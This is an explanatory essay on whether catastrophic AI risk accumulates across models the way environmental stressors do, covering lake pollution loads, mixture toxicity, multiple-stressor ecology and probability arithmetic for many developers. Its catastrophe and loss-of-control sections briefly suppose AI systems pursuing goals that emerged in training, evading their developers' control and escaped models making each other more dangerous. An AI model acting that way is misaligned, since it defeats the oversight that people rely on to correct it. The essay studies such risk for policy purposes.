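# Whether catastrophic AI risk accumulates across models the way environmental stressors do

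## What cumulative effects assessment does and why AI raises the same question

In environmental regulation, cumulative effects assessment considers the effects of a proposed project, such as a mine or a pulp mill, together with those of past, present and foreseeable projects, because many small loads of pollution can together ruin a river that could withstand any one of them. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar worry. Many companies train and release AI models, any of which may carry a small chance of contributing to a disaster, but the companies and their regulators mostly examine these models one at a time. That is a mistake if the risks build up across models the way pollution builds up in a river. If they combine in some other way, a regulator who borrows the environmental method could measure the wrong thing.

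### Many outfalls, one lake

The standard American definition of a cumulative impact dates from 1978, when the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the US president, issued regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act. *Cumulative impact* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines it as the result of an action's incremental impact "when added to other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", no matter which agency or person undertakes them. Such impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions" over time.

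That text no longer has legal force. The council withdrew all its regulations under the act in February 2025 and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) gives the legal ground that the council had no authority to bind other agencies. The idea is widely used elsewhere. The Government of Canada's *About cumulative effects* gives five definitions from five Canadian bodies. They differ on whether to count natural processes or social effects, but all include effects that are individually minor and collectively significant.

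As an example with invented numbers, suppose ten factories each want to build an outfall into a lake that holds trout. The lake is the receptor, the thing that bears the load. The load is phosphorus, which feeds algae. When the algae die and rot, they use up the oxygen that the trout need. The lake's capacity is 1,000 kilograms of phosphorus a year, the most it can take before the trout start to die. Farms and streams already bring in 400 kilograms a year, and each factory would add 80.

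The regulator also needs a significance threshold, the point at which an effect is serious enough to justify refusing a permit or demanding changes. Suppose it is a tenth of the lake's capacity, or 100 kilograms. Each factory discharges less than that, so a regulator who reviews the applications one by one approves all ten, and the load reaches 1,200 kilograms. The trout start dying when the eighth outfall opens and the load goes from 960 to 1,040 kilograms, although the eighth factory is no dirtier than the first. The arithmetic in each review is correct, but it covers only one factory's discharge, while the trout are exposed to the total load.

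A cumulative assessor starts instead with how much the lake can take. It already receives 400 kilograms, which leaves room for 600 more. The assessor can permit seven factories at 80 kilograms each and refuse the other three, or permit all ten if each cuts its discharge to 60.

Real assessments follow the same order with more steps. Under the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Policy Framework for Assessing Cumulative Effects under the Impact Assessment Act* (2023), the assessor picks the components of the environment or society that matter, sets boundaries in space and time for each, and lists the other activities that affect it. The list must include future projects that are certain to go ahead, and should generally include foreseeable ones, such as a project whose backers have publicly said they will apply for permits. The assessor then predicts the combined effect, looks for ways to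 reduce it, judges how significant the remaining effect is, and plans the follow-up.

The *Cumulative Effects Assessment Practitioners Guide* (Hegmann, Cocklin and colleagues, 1999), a manual for Canadian assessors, treats it as a fundamental principle that a cumulative effect can be significant even when each project's own assessment has found its effect insignificant. One example is a housing development called Eagle Terrace and its effect on the habitat of a songbird, Swainson's thrush. Existing developments had already removed 38% of the moderate-quality habitat in the region, foreseeable ones would remove another 7.2%, and Eagle Terrace would remove 0.1%. Eagle Terrace's own effect is negligible, and the same could have been said of many of the other developments, but together they would remove about 45% of this habitat.

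Hegmann and colleagues also acknowledge that the method often lacks its most important number, the limit. Regulators have set limits for many pollutants in air and water. In the Yukon, for example, any number of placer miners (who wash gold out of river gravel) could work a stream until its sediment reached a fixed limit, which for one class of stream was 200 milligrams per litre above the natural level. Most land ecosystems have no such limit, so the assessor relies on professional judgement. The lake example is simple in another way too, because its loads add together, whereas environmental stressors often combine in more complicated ways.

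### Catastrophe and four routes to it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems cause, or materially contribute to, harm on a scale far beyond ordinary accidents and crimes. There is no agreement on where that scale begins. In the first version of its safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The UK government's register of national risks uses a threshold of more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, sets a much lower threshold of about 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. When assessing how risks combine, the exact threshold matters less than applying the same one to every model over the same period. Below, "total risk" means the chance of catastrophe from all AI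 systems together over a stated period.

People who write about these risks describe several ways a model could lead to a catastrophe, including through biological and chemical weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, says in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that a model could supply specialist knowledge, identify new agents or improve a production method. The fear is that a small group could then do what only a few well-funded states could do before. A person would still carry out the attack, but would need less skill and money to do it.

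Large cyberattacks are another route to catastrophe. A model helps to find software flaws, write the code that exploits them and run the operation against critical infrastructure. An attack that takes down several essential systems at once might be catastrophic, while theft from a single firm is not.

Loss of control does not require an attacker. An AI system might pursue objectives that emerged in training and conflict with what people want, and it might evade the control of its developer or user. It might also speed up AI research, so that capabilities grow faster than anyone can check them. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described these risks as entirely novel, with no established framework for assessing them.

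Institutions can also erode slowly. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how AI-powered misinformation could gradually break down trust in democratic institutions. It also describes how automation could spread across many parts of society until its combined impact is catastrophic, even though no single system posed a catastrophic threat. Company policies are poorly suited to such gradual harms. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted only devastation "directly caused by an AI model", and the Frontier Model Forum considers such policies most useful for harms that could be sudden or irreversible. The Forum's list of areas on which companies are converging includes weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, but not the slow erosion of institutions.

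### Models, safeguards and two ways of counting risk

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Laws need something easier to measure, so SB 53 uses training computation as a rough proxy for capability, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from being misused or from doing harm by itself. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and limit who has access. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, the developer loses control over much of this after release. Downloaded copies keep the trained refusals, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that later fine-tuning (further training by whoever holds a copy) can weaken them.

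Two measures of a model's risk recur in the debate. Absolute risk is the total risk that a model poses, and marginal risk is the risk that it adds compared with a stated baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list the baselines in use: human performance without the model, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model.

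Suppose that without modern AI the chance of a catastrophic attack over ten years is 10 in 1,000, and that after a company releases a certain model the chance is 15 in 1,000. Attacks that use the model account for 6 of the 15, but one of those 6 would have succeeded anyway with a library and a search engine. The model's absolute risk is then 6 in 1,000, and its marginal risk against a world without modern AI is 5 in 1,000. Now a second company releases a nearly identical model to the same public. It gives would-be attackers nothing they lacked, so the overall chance stays at about 15 in 1,000. Some attackers will use the second model, so its absolute risk is above zero. But its marginal risk against a baseline that includes the first model is about zero, which could never be true of an eleventh outfall on the lake.

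Companies tend to favour marginal risk because catastrophes are rare and the evidence about them is thin. Williams and colleagues explain that a comparison can be meaningful even when nobody can defend an absolute figure. The choice of baseline is disputed, since some baselines can hide a rise in total risk.

### One model at a time

By October 2025, thirteen AI developers had published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing the most severe risks from their own models. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), companies commonly set capability thresholds, attach safeguards to each, and test which thresholds a model has crossed. Usually, the developer first checks whether the model could enable extreme harm if released without further safeguards. If it could, the developer adds safeguards and then decides whether they are good enough for release or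 further training. Developers mainly use other companies' models as a baseline, if they consider them at all.

The law follows the same pattern. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), SB 53 requires certain developers to publish a framework and to post a report before they make a new frontier model available to others. In the California State Assembly's summary before the vote, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk also concerns what one developer's handling of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws that also centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that the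 European Union's AI Act, SB 53 and the commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for risk assessments but leave the details of how to do them largely undefined.

In the lake example, each factory tests its own pipe, but the public has reason to care about the total. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose combined estimates put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for each of 24 types of AI risk, even assuming that companies and governments adopt cost-effective mitigations. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, and biases may have inflated them. They apply to types of risk, not individual models, so no company could confirm or refute them by testing its own model.

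Kasirzadeh raised the possibility that a family of models, each below the threshold for catastrophic risk, might together exceed it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review by Marta Ziosi of Oxford University and 28 co-authors, lists among its unsolved problems how to keep risk measurement sensitive to "ecosystem-level risk accumulation". Neither work shows that such accumulation is happening. Whether it can happen depends on the accumulation structure, the rule by which the risks of single models combine into the total risk.

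So does the total behave like the lake? The lake fills because every outfall reaches the same water, because the loads add, and because the water has a limit. AI models might share all of these features, or some, or none, and the answer may differ between a biological attack and the slow decline of an institution. The candidate structures are these:

- Each model may bring its own separate chance of disaster, so that the total grows with every model that developers release.
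- Many models may strain one limited capacity, such as a society's ability to fix security flaws, and do serious damage only when the combined strain exceeds it.
- The most capable model may set the total by itself, with weaker models adding almost nothing.
- The least safeguarded model may set it, if attackers can choose among all the models that are capable enough and will pick the one that resists them least.
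- Dangerous capability may spread from model to model and from user to user, so that past releases stay in the total because nobody can recall them.
- AI systems may interact to produce harm that none of them could produce alone, or fail together because they share a flaw or a trigger, which engineers call common-cause failure.

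## How environmental stressors combine

The ten outfalls overwhelmed the lake because their phosphorus added together. Addition works well for a single pollutant and for chemicals that do harm in the same way. It is less reliable for unlike stressors, such as warming and pesticides, and ecologists still disagree about how often it fails.

### One pollutant in one lake

In the United States, the Clean Water Act requires each state to list its impaired waters and to work out a total maximum daily load (TMDL) for them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then approves or rejects the result. EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* (2026) defines a TMDL as the most of a given pollutant that can enter a water body while the water still meets its quality standard, and gives an equation for dividing it up:

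TMDL = ΣWLA + ΣLA + MOS

The wasteload allocations (WLA) go to point sources, such as factories and sewage works, which need a permit to discharge. The load allocations (LA) cover everything else, including farm runoff and natural background. MOS is a margin of safety.

Suppose that all ten factories in the earlier example have opened. The lake receives 1,200 kilograms of phosphorus a year against a capacity of 1,000, and the state lists it as impaired. Each factory discharges 80 kilograms, farms contribute 250 and streams bring in another 150 naturally. The state sets aside 100 kilograms as a margin, in case it has overestimated the capacity. That leaves 900 to share out, so it needs cuts of 300. It asks the farms to go down from 250 to 200 and each factory from 80 to 55. The factories then have 550 kilograms between them, the farms and streams have 350, and with the margin the total is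 1,000. (A real plan would also allow for differences between seasons.)

The law requires the margin to "take into account any lack of knowledge", according to *Approaches to Defining TMDL Margins of Safety*. A state with poor measurements should therefore hold back more than 100 kilograms, which would require deeper cuts from the factories and farms. How to divide the cuts is a separate choice. Factory cuts are easier to enforce because factories' allocations go into their permits, whereas cuts on farms may depend on incentives such as cost-sharing.

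Phosphorus loads from different pipes can be added together because a kilogram has the same effect on the lake whichever pipe it came from. But the lake has a limit, so the damage does not rise in proportion to the total load and cannot be added up in the same way.

A TMDL also typically covers one pollutant at a time. In EPA's example, a water body with three pollutants might need three TMDLs. Each pollutant could then stay within its limit while the combination still harms the fish.

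### Mixtures of chemicals

Adding up kilograms of different chemicals makes little sense when one may be a thousand times as toxic as another. Toxicologists use two standard models to predict a mixture's effects.

Concentration addition scales each chemical by its potency. Let c_i be the concentration of chemical i in the water, and EC_i the concentration at which that chemical alone would have some chosen effect, such as killing half the fish. The mixture has that effect when

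c_1/EC_1 + c_2/EC_2 + … + c_n/EC_n = 1

Suppose pesticide A kills half the fish at 10 micrograms per litre and pesticide B kills half at 40. For water with 5 micrograms of A and 20 of B per litre, the sum is 5/10 + 20/40 = 1, so the model predicts that half the fish will die. In effect, it treats B as a diluted form of A.

Independent action combines the effects instead of the doses. If E_i is the fraction of fish that chemical i would kill by itself at its concentration in the water, the mixture kills

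E = 1 − (1 − E_1)(1 − E_2)…(1 − E_n)

If one chemical alone kills 20% of the fish and another kills 30%, then 80% survive the first, and 70% of those also survive the second, which leaves 56%. The mixture kills 44%. That is less than 50% because 6% of the fish would have died from either chemical, and a fish can die only once. (The same algebra gives the chance of at least one accident among AI systems that fail independently.)

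The models can disagree widely about mixtures of many chemicals at low doses. Take ten chemicals, each at a tenth of the concentration that would kill half the fish. Under concentration addition, the ten tenths add up to one full dose, so half the fish die. Under independent action, the result depends on how many fish each chemical kills alone at that low dose. If each kills none, the mixture kills none. If each kills 1%, the mixture kills 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. If each kills 10%, the mixture kills 65%. Neither model is therefore always the more cautious one, since either can predict more deaths than the other.

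That last case matters to regulators who set limits chemical by chemical, at levels where each chemical seems harmless. Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp tested it in *Something from "Nothing"* (2002) by exposing yeast cells to eight chemicals that weakly mimic the hormone oestrogen. They kept each chemical below the concentration at which it had an observable effect, and the mixture still had a significant one. *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture of Estrogenic Chemicals* (2005) describes a similar result in live fish, where chemicals at individually ineffective concentrations together produced an effect of more than 50%. Concentration addition explains how this can happen. Each chemical contributes too little to detect when tested alone, but the contributions accumulate.

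Chemicals that mimic oestrogen are a favourable case for concentration addition, because they act on the body in the same way. Evans, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2012), in *Additive Mixture Effects of Estrogenic Chemicals in Human Cell-Based Assays*, note that the model predicts the effects of such mixtures well in cell tests, though some studies have found small deviations. Toxicologists generally expect concentration addition to hold for chemicals that share a mechanism, and independent action to hold for chemicals with unrelated mechanisms. When the mechanisms are unknown, as they often are, *A Comparative Multi-System Approach to Characterizing Bioactivity of Commonly Occurring Chemicals* gives concentration addition as the suggested default.

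A mixture is synergistic if its effect is greater than the model predicts, and antagonistic if its effect is smaller. Regulators worry most about synergy, which seems to be fairly rare among chemicals. *Mixture Toxicity in Human Health* (2026) cites a review by Nina Cedergreen, *Quantifying Synergy* (2014), which found true synergy in about 7% of 194 two-chemical mixtures. Most of the others were additive. However, *An Overview of Literature Topics Related to Current Concepts, Methods, Tools* cites a review of ecotoxicology by Holmstrup and colleagues that reported many examples of synergy and few of antagonism. The same overview says that ecologists routinely use additive models and regard them as cautious.

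### Stressors of different kinds

Warming and a pesticide have no common unit, so ecologists cannot add their doses even after scaling them. Instead, they compare effects using a null model, a rule that predicts the combined effect of two stressors from the effect of each alone. They call any departure from the prediction an interaction. *Synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors* (Folt et al., 1999) compared three such rules with results from laboratory experiments that combined heat, a toxin and scarce food.

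Suppose a pond has 100 species, of which 60 would remain with warming alone and 50 with a pesticide alone. In the table, C is the number of species without either stressor, and A and B are the numbers with each stressor alone. The formulas and conditions come from *Hypothesis‐Driven Research on Multiple Stressors* (Pimentel, Albini and colleagues, 2025).

| Null model | Species left under both stressors | When it fits |
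|---|---|---|
| Additive | A + B − C = 60 + 50 − 100 = 10 | Species sensitive to one stressor tolerate the other |
| Multiplicative | A × B / C = 60 × 50 / 100 = 30 | Sensitivity to one is unrelated to sensitivity to the other |
| Dominance | The smaller of A and B = 50 | The same species are sensitive to both |

The multiplicative model is equivalent to independent action. If warming alone removes 40% of species and a pesticide alone removes 50%, together they remove 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. Under the dominance model, the weaker stressor makes no difference, because the stronger one removes every species that the weaker one would have.

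Ecologists usually use the additive model, but it can give impossible answers. If warming alone left only 40 species and a second stressor alone removed 50, the model would predict that minus 10 species survive both. Pimentel and colleagues point out that most biological quantities cannot fall below zero, so a result can differ from the additive prediction even when the stressors don't affect each other.

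The choice of null model also determines what counts as synergy. Suppose an ecologist applies both stressors to the pond and finds 20 species left. That result is antagonistic under the additive model, which predicted 10, but synergistic under the multiplicative model, which predicted 30.

### Counting interactions

Ecologists have pooled hundreds of experiments to find out which pattern is most common. *Interactive and cumulative effects of multiple human stressors in marine systems* (Crain et al., 2008) synthesised 171 studies that had manipulated two or more stressors. Effects were additive in 26% of the studies, synergistic in 36% and antagonistic in 38%. The overall effect across the studies was synergistic. Adding a third stressor changed the interaction significantly in two-thirds of cases and doubled the number of synergies, which is worrying because wild ecosystems almost always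 face more than two stressors.

*Net effects of multiple stressors in freshwater ecosystems* (Jackson, Loewen and colleagues, 2016) collected 286 responses from 88 papers. Each experiment had measured a control, each stressor alone and both together. The main tally used 230 of the responses, to avoid counting the same experiment several times. Of these, 41% were antagonistic, 28% synergistic and 16% additive. In the other 15%, the combined effect went in the opposite direction from the sum of the separate effects. On average, the combined effect was smaller than that sum. Jackson and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the worse stressor overrides the weaker one, as in the dominance model.

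*Interactions among ecosystem stressors and their importance in conservation* (Côté et al., 2016) reviewed four decades of ecological literature and concluded that synergies are not the most common type of interaction, despite the attention they get.

Simple addition appeared to fail in about three-quarters of the marine studies and more than four-fifths of the freshwater responses, but those shares are uncertain. Jackson and colleagues counted a response as additive whenever the 95% confidence interval around the interaction included zero. Small, noisy experiments have wide intervals, so they tend to be counted as additive whatever the stressors did. Researchers can also mistake which null model they tested, because standard regression tests the additive model on raw data and the multiplicative model on logarithms. Pimentel and colleagues cite a finding that about a third of the marine studies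 in the 2008 synthesis had used logarithms but discussed their results as if they had tested the additive model.

A more recent meta-analysis suggests that many of the reported interactions may be noise. Schäfer, Baikova and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Biodiversity Loss on Freshwater Ecosystem Functions Increase With the Number of Stressors*, analysed 51 freshwater datasets and measured how far combined effects departed from a multiplicative null model. Earlier meta-analyses had rarely reported the size of these departures. They counted an effect as synergistic only if it was more than twice the prediction, and as antagonistic only if less than half. For the number of species or other groups present, they found no synergy, and antagonism in only 1% of cases. For ecosystem functions, such as the decomposition of leaves, 3% of cases were synergistic and 14% antagonistic. They conclude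 that chance may account for most of the departures.

*Local stressors mask the effects of warming in freshwater ecosystems* (Morris, Loewen and colleagues, 2022) compared 296 responses to warming combined with a second stressor against the predictions of the three null models. The dominance model was closest in 52% of cases, and the additive and multiplicative models in 23% each. When one stressor was much stronger than the other, the additive model was closest in only 12% of cases. In 77% of all cases, however, the observed response fell outside the range of the three models' predictions.

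The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests were very different. Morris and colleagues counted a response as outside the range however small the gap was, so a noisy measurement could easily fall outside it when the three predictions were close together. Schäfer and colleagues accepted anything from half to twice the prediction, a band wide enough that a real interaction of moderate size could fit inside it. Neither result favours the simple sum in particular. The data from Schäfer and colleagues mostly fitted multiplication, within those wide limits, and in the data from Morris and colleagues the stronger stressor alone was the best predictor more often than the sum was.

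Evidence from wild populations better supports an additive model. *Halting predicted vertebrate declines requires tackling multiple drivers of biodiversity loss* (2026) compares the trends of animal populations under several threats with the sum of the trends under single threats. Depending on the threat and the model, 61% to 100% of the combinations were additive, and synergies were the least common type. These data reflect actual threats in the wild, but they lack the controls of an experiment.

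*Studying interactions among anthropogenic stressors in freshwater ecosystems* (Orr, Macaulay and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,396 experiments with multiple stressors, of which 79% took place in laboratories and 40% lasted less than a week. Such experiments may not show how a lake would respond over ten years, as species adapt, die out or replace one another.

### When one component dominates

An assessor may not need to settle which model is right if one chemical accounts for nearly all of a mixture's toxicity, because every model then gives about the same answer as assessing that chemical alone. Price and Han (2011) turned this into a simple test in *Maximum Cumulative Ratio (MCR) as a Tool for Assessing the Value*. Both worked at Dow Chemical, which has an interest in how regulators assess mixtures, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

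The first step is to divide the dose of each chemical by the permitted dose, which gives its hazard quotient. The sum of the quotients is the hazard index, and a value above 1 is a cause for concern. The maximum cumulative ratio is then

MCR = hazard index / largest single hazard quotient

Price and Han imagine two people who are each exposed to five chemicals. The first person's quotients are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Each chemical is within its own limit, but the quotients add up to 3, which is three times the level of concern. The ratio of the total to the largest quotient is 3/0.8, or about 3.8. The second person's quotients are 2.7, 0.29 and three tiny ones. They also add up to 3, but the ratio is only 1.1. A regulator who checked the chemicals one at a time would catch the second person's exposure but wrongly clear the first person's.

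The ratio ranges from 1, when one chemical supplies all the toxicity, to the number of chemicals, when they all contribute equally. A one-at-a-time review misses a share of the toxicity equal to 1 − 1/MCR, which is 73% for the first person and about 10% for the second.

Price and Han then calculated the ratio for 3,099 samples of American surface water from 1992 to 2001, each with at least five detectable pesticides or breakdown products. Only about 2% of the samples had a hazard index above 1. In those samples the ratio averaged about 1.3, even though the laboratories had tested for dozens of chemicals. The worst samples were dangerous because of one or two chemicals that were very toxic or very concentrated. Counting only the most harmful chemical in each would have missed 20% to 25% of the toxicity on average. The less toxic samples tended to have higher ratios, meaning that their toxicity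 was spread more evenly across chemicals.

This result applies to pesticides in the water of that period, and it rests on some unrealistic assumptions. Price and Han assumed that people drank the water every day, although many samples came from small streams that don't supply drinking water. They also assumed from the start that toxicities add. Other mixtures could have much higher ratios, so an assessor has to calculate the ratio for each case. An assessor could also do this for a set of AI models.

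Regulators use the ratio to decide where to spend their effort. *Guidance Document on Scientific criteria for grouping chemicals into assessment groups*, which the European Food Safety Authority issued in 2021, says that a ratio of 1 makes a combined assessment unnecessary. *Prospective aquatic risk assessment for chemical mixtures in agricultural landscapes* uses it as one step in sorting mixtures. If any chemical exceeds its own limit, that chemical is already a concern. If the quotients sum to less than 1, the mixture is of low concern. In the remaining mixtures, the quotients exceed 1 only when added together. If such a mixture has a ratio above 2, no single chemical dominates, and the choice between concentration addition and independent action matters most.

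### When adding is sound and when it is a convenience

Adding loads is sound when they have a common unit and reach the same receptor. Phosphorus in a lake meets both conditions, and chemicals with a shared mechanism approximately meet them once the assessor has scaled each by its potency. Adding separate effects, as the additive null model does, also requires that the stressors harm different species or individuals and that the sum stay below a natural limit, such as the loss of every species.

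Assessors often add the effects of stressors without checking whether adding is justified, because they need some rule and lack the data for a better one. Orr and colleagues counted 909 distinct stressors in the freshwater experiments, which make more than 400,000 possible pairs, not counting combinations of three or different doses. Côté and colleagues accept that nobody will ever measure every interaction, and recommend actions that would work whatever the type of interaction.

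Adding the effects of stressors often gives a cautious estimate of the total, since antagonism was more common than synergy in the freshwater experiments. Caution is the usual defence of adding, but the estimate can still mislead a manager who has to decide what to do. *Managing for Interactions between Local and Global Stressors of Ecosystems* (Brown, Saunders and colleagues, 2013) describes how managers try to make up for climate change, which they cannot stop locally, by reducing local stressors such as overfishing. This strategy assumes that the effects of the two kinds of stressor add together or reinforce each other.

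Banning the pesticide would leave 60 species in the pond under any of the three models, because only the warming would remain. If the stressors add, the ban raises the number of species from 10 to 60. If the stronger stressor dominates, the ban raises the number only from 50 to 60, and it would save no species if warming were the stronger stressor.

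## When separate chances of disaster add up

Ten AI developers might endanger the public much as the ten factories endangered the lake, if each brings its own separate chance of disaster. However, chances don't add up the way amounts of phosphorus do. Two factories that discharge 80 kilograms each put 160 kilograms into the lake, but two developers that each have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe can't have a 160% chance between them. The total risk is the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe, so a case in which both do counts only once.

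### From single chances to a total

Let p_i be the chance that developer i causes a catastrophe over some period, such as ten years. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − p_i. If the failures are independent, meaning that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely, the chance that every developer avoids catastrophe is the product of these terms. The total risk is whatever remains, which gives the formula for independent action again, with developers in place of chemicals:

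P = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

For two developers, the chance that at least one fails is p_1 + p_2 − p_1p_2. The last term corrects for the cases in which both fail, which a simple sum counts twice. For ten developers at 1% each, the sum is 10% and the formula gives 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. The 45 possible pairs of developers, each with a 0.01% chance of both failing, account for nearly all of the difference.

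The overlap grows quickly as the single chances get larger.

| Chance for each of ten developers | Simple sum | Total if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 100% | 65% |

Reliability engineers use the same shortcut when they add up the probabilities of the different ways a machine could fail. PTC's *Cut Set Summation*, a page in a reliability software manual, accepts it for small probabilities but warns that larger ones can produce a sum above 1.

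AI risk may be too large to estimate by simply adding up each developer's chance of causing disaster. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 1,321 AI researchers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. These are opinions about AI as a whole, not any one developer, but the size of the total affects how to divide it. If ten developers are equally risky and independent, a total of 5% works out to about 0.5% each, the same as dividing by ten. A total of 50% works out to 6.7% each, whereas dividing by ten would give 5%.

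The lake could absorb seven outfalls before the trout started to die, but the first AI developer already brings a 1% chance of catastrophe. Since even one developer adds risk, the public has to decide how much total risk it will accept. If it accepts 5%, there is room for five developers at 1% each, or for ten that each cut their risk to 0.5%. A regulator who approved every developer at or below 1% would make the same mistake as the one who approved all ten factories, because ten developers at 1% each bring the total risk to 9.6%.

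### When failures share a cause

Independence is a strong assumption. If all ten developers used the same flawed training method, they might all fail together or not at all, and the total chance would be 1%. The total cannot be lower than the largest single chance or higher than the sum, however the failures are related. For these ten developers, it lies between 1% and 10%, and assuming independence gives a figure close to the top of that range.

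Nuclear engineers developed the beta-factor model for the cases in between. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it in a handbook on assessing risk at reactors. The model splits each component's chance of failure, Q, into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The first part covers failures that affect one component alone. The second covers failures from a shared cause, which the model assumes will disable every component in the group at once. Components fail independently when β is 0 and always fail together when β is 1. The model leaves out causes that disable only some components, so most reactor operators have moved to more detailed models. The NRC still considers this one useful when data on shared causes are limited or missing, as they are for AI.

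Suppose that β is one half for the ten developers. Each then has a 0.5% chance of failing by itself, and there is one further 0.5% chance of a shared failure. That makes eleven separate chances of 0.5%, so the total is 1 − 0.995^11, or about 5.4%. In general,

P = 1 − (1 − βp)(1 − (1 − β)p)^n

With a β of 0.1 the total is 8.7%, and with a β of 0.9 it is 1.9%.

Nuclear engineers worry about shared causes of failure because they can disable a plant's backups together. Suppose a plant has two emergency generators and needs only one. If each fails one time in 100, independently, both fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each generator's failures come from a shared cause, both fail about 11 times in 10,000. With AI, one developer's failure may be enough for a catastrophe, so a shared cause lowers the total chance of one if each developer's own chance of failure stays the same.

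Nobody has measured β for catastrophic AI failures. The NRC has decades of records to work from, and even so its handbook says there is no guidance on how to weigh the things that tie components together, such as their design, environment and maintenance. It also warns that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. That warning seems relevant to AI companies, which compete with one another but build their models in similar ways. The reactor data point the other way: in a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. Separately run organisations may therefore share fewer failures than their similar equipment would suggest, though reactors are a distant comparison. (Researchers have measured how often AI models make the same ordinary errors, which is some evidence about β but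 not a measurement of it.)

### Loss of control

Adding up each model's chance of causing disaster makes more sense for loss of control than for misuse. An attacker who already has one capable model may gain nothing from a second, but a model can escape control without an attacker choosing to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as involving "one or more" systems outside anyone's control, so a single system is enough, and a safe model at one company does not obviously prevent another company's model from escaping control.

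Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) use this case to criticise companies that judge their own risk against their competitors'. They write that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, two such models could double it. The combined chance is 1.99% if the models fail independently, about 1.5% if half of each one's risk is shared, and 1% if they always fail together. So the chance roughly doubles only if the risks are mostly separate. Williams and colleagues also worry that escaped models might make each other more dangerous, an interaction that could push the combined risk above the sum of the separate risks.

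How separate the risks are depends on why a model would escape. One company might skip a test, ignore a warning or leave its computers poorly secured. Mistakes like these are largely separate, so each additional company adds another chance of one. But today's training methods might also produce models with dangerous goals at any company that uses those methods, in which case most of the risk is common to all of them.

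Suppose there is a 10% chance that the common training method is unsafe. If it is unsafe, each developer has a 10% chance of losing control of a model, and if it is safe, none of them do. Each developer's overall chance is 1%, as before. With ten developers, the chance that at least one loses control is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^10), or about 6.5%. With a hundred developers, the formula for independent risks would give 63%, but here the chance can't exceed 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the method is safe for everyone.

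According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about loss of control because they disagree about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. The first two are mostly questions about the technology in general, so much of the uncertainty is probably shared across models. The formula that assumes independent risks is therefore better treated as an upper estimate than a best guess.

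### Krueger's argument against marginal risk

The AI researcher David Krueger has used similar arithmetic to attack the use of marginal risk in AI policy. His example is a laboratory that experiments with dangerous viruses so carelessly that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. Learning that a second laboratory is equally careless doesn't make the first one's conduct acceptable. The numbers support him, at least if the laboratories' accidents are independent. One laboratory has an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and together they have a 21% chance.

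Krueger also argues that marginal risk can't be very small when there are so few developers. He counts three to ten at the frontier, depending on the definition, so one developer's marginal risk should naively be between a third and a tenth of the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too. If ten companies each add one percentage point in a month because one point seems tolerable, the total rises by ten points.

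In a footnote, he gives two reasons why this calculation overstates marginal risk. The developers use similar technology, so their risks are correlated. The outcome may also be overdetermined, as when two AI systems go rogue and either alone would have killed everyone, so that removing one would not save anyone.

Overdetermination matters most when the danger is greatest. Suppose that ten independent developers each have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 99.9%, and without one of the developers it would be 99.8%. Each developer could truthfully say that its marginal risk is a tenth of a percentage point, although its absolute risk is 50%. If each had a 1% chance instead, the tenth developer would add about 0.9 points, nearly its whole absolute risk. A low marginal risk can therefore mean either that a developer is safe or that the others are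 already so dangerous that one more adds little to the total risk.

Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that protecting the worker would have made no difference, because the other four mines would have caused the cancer anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

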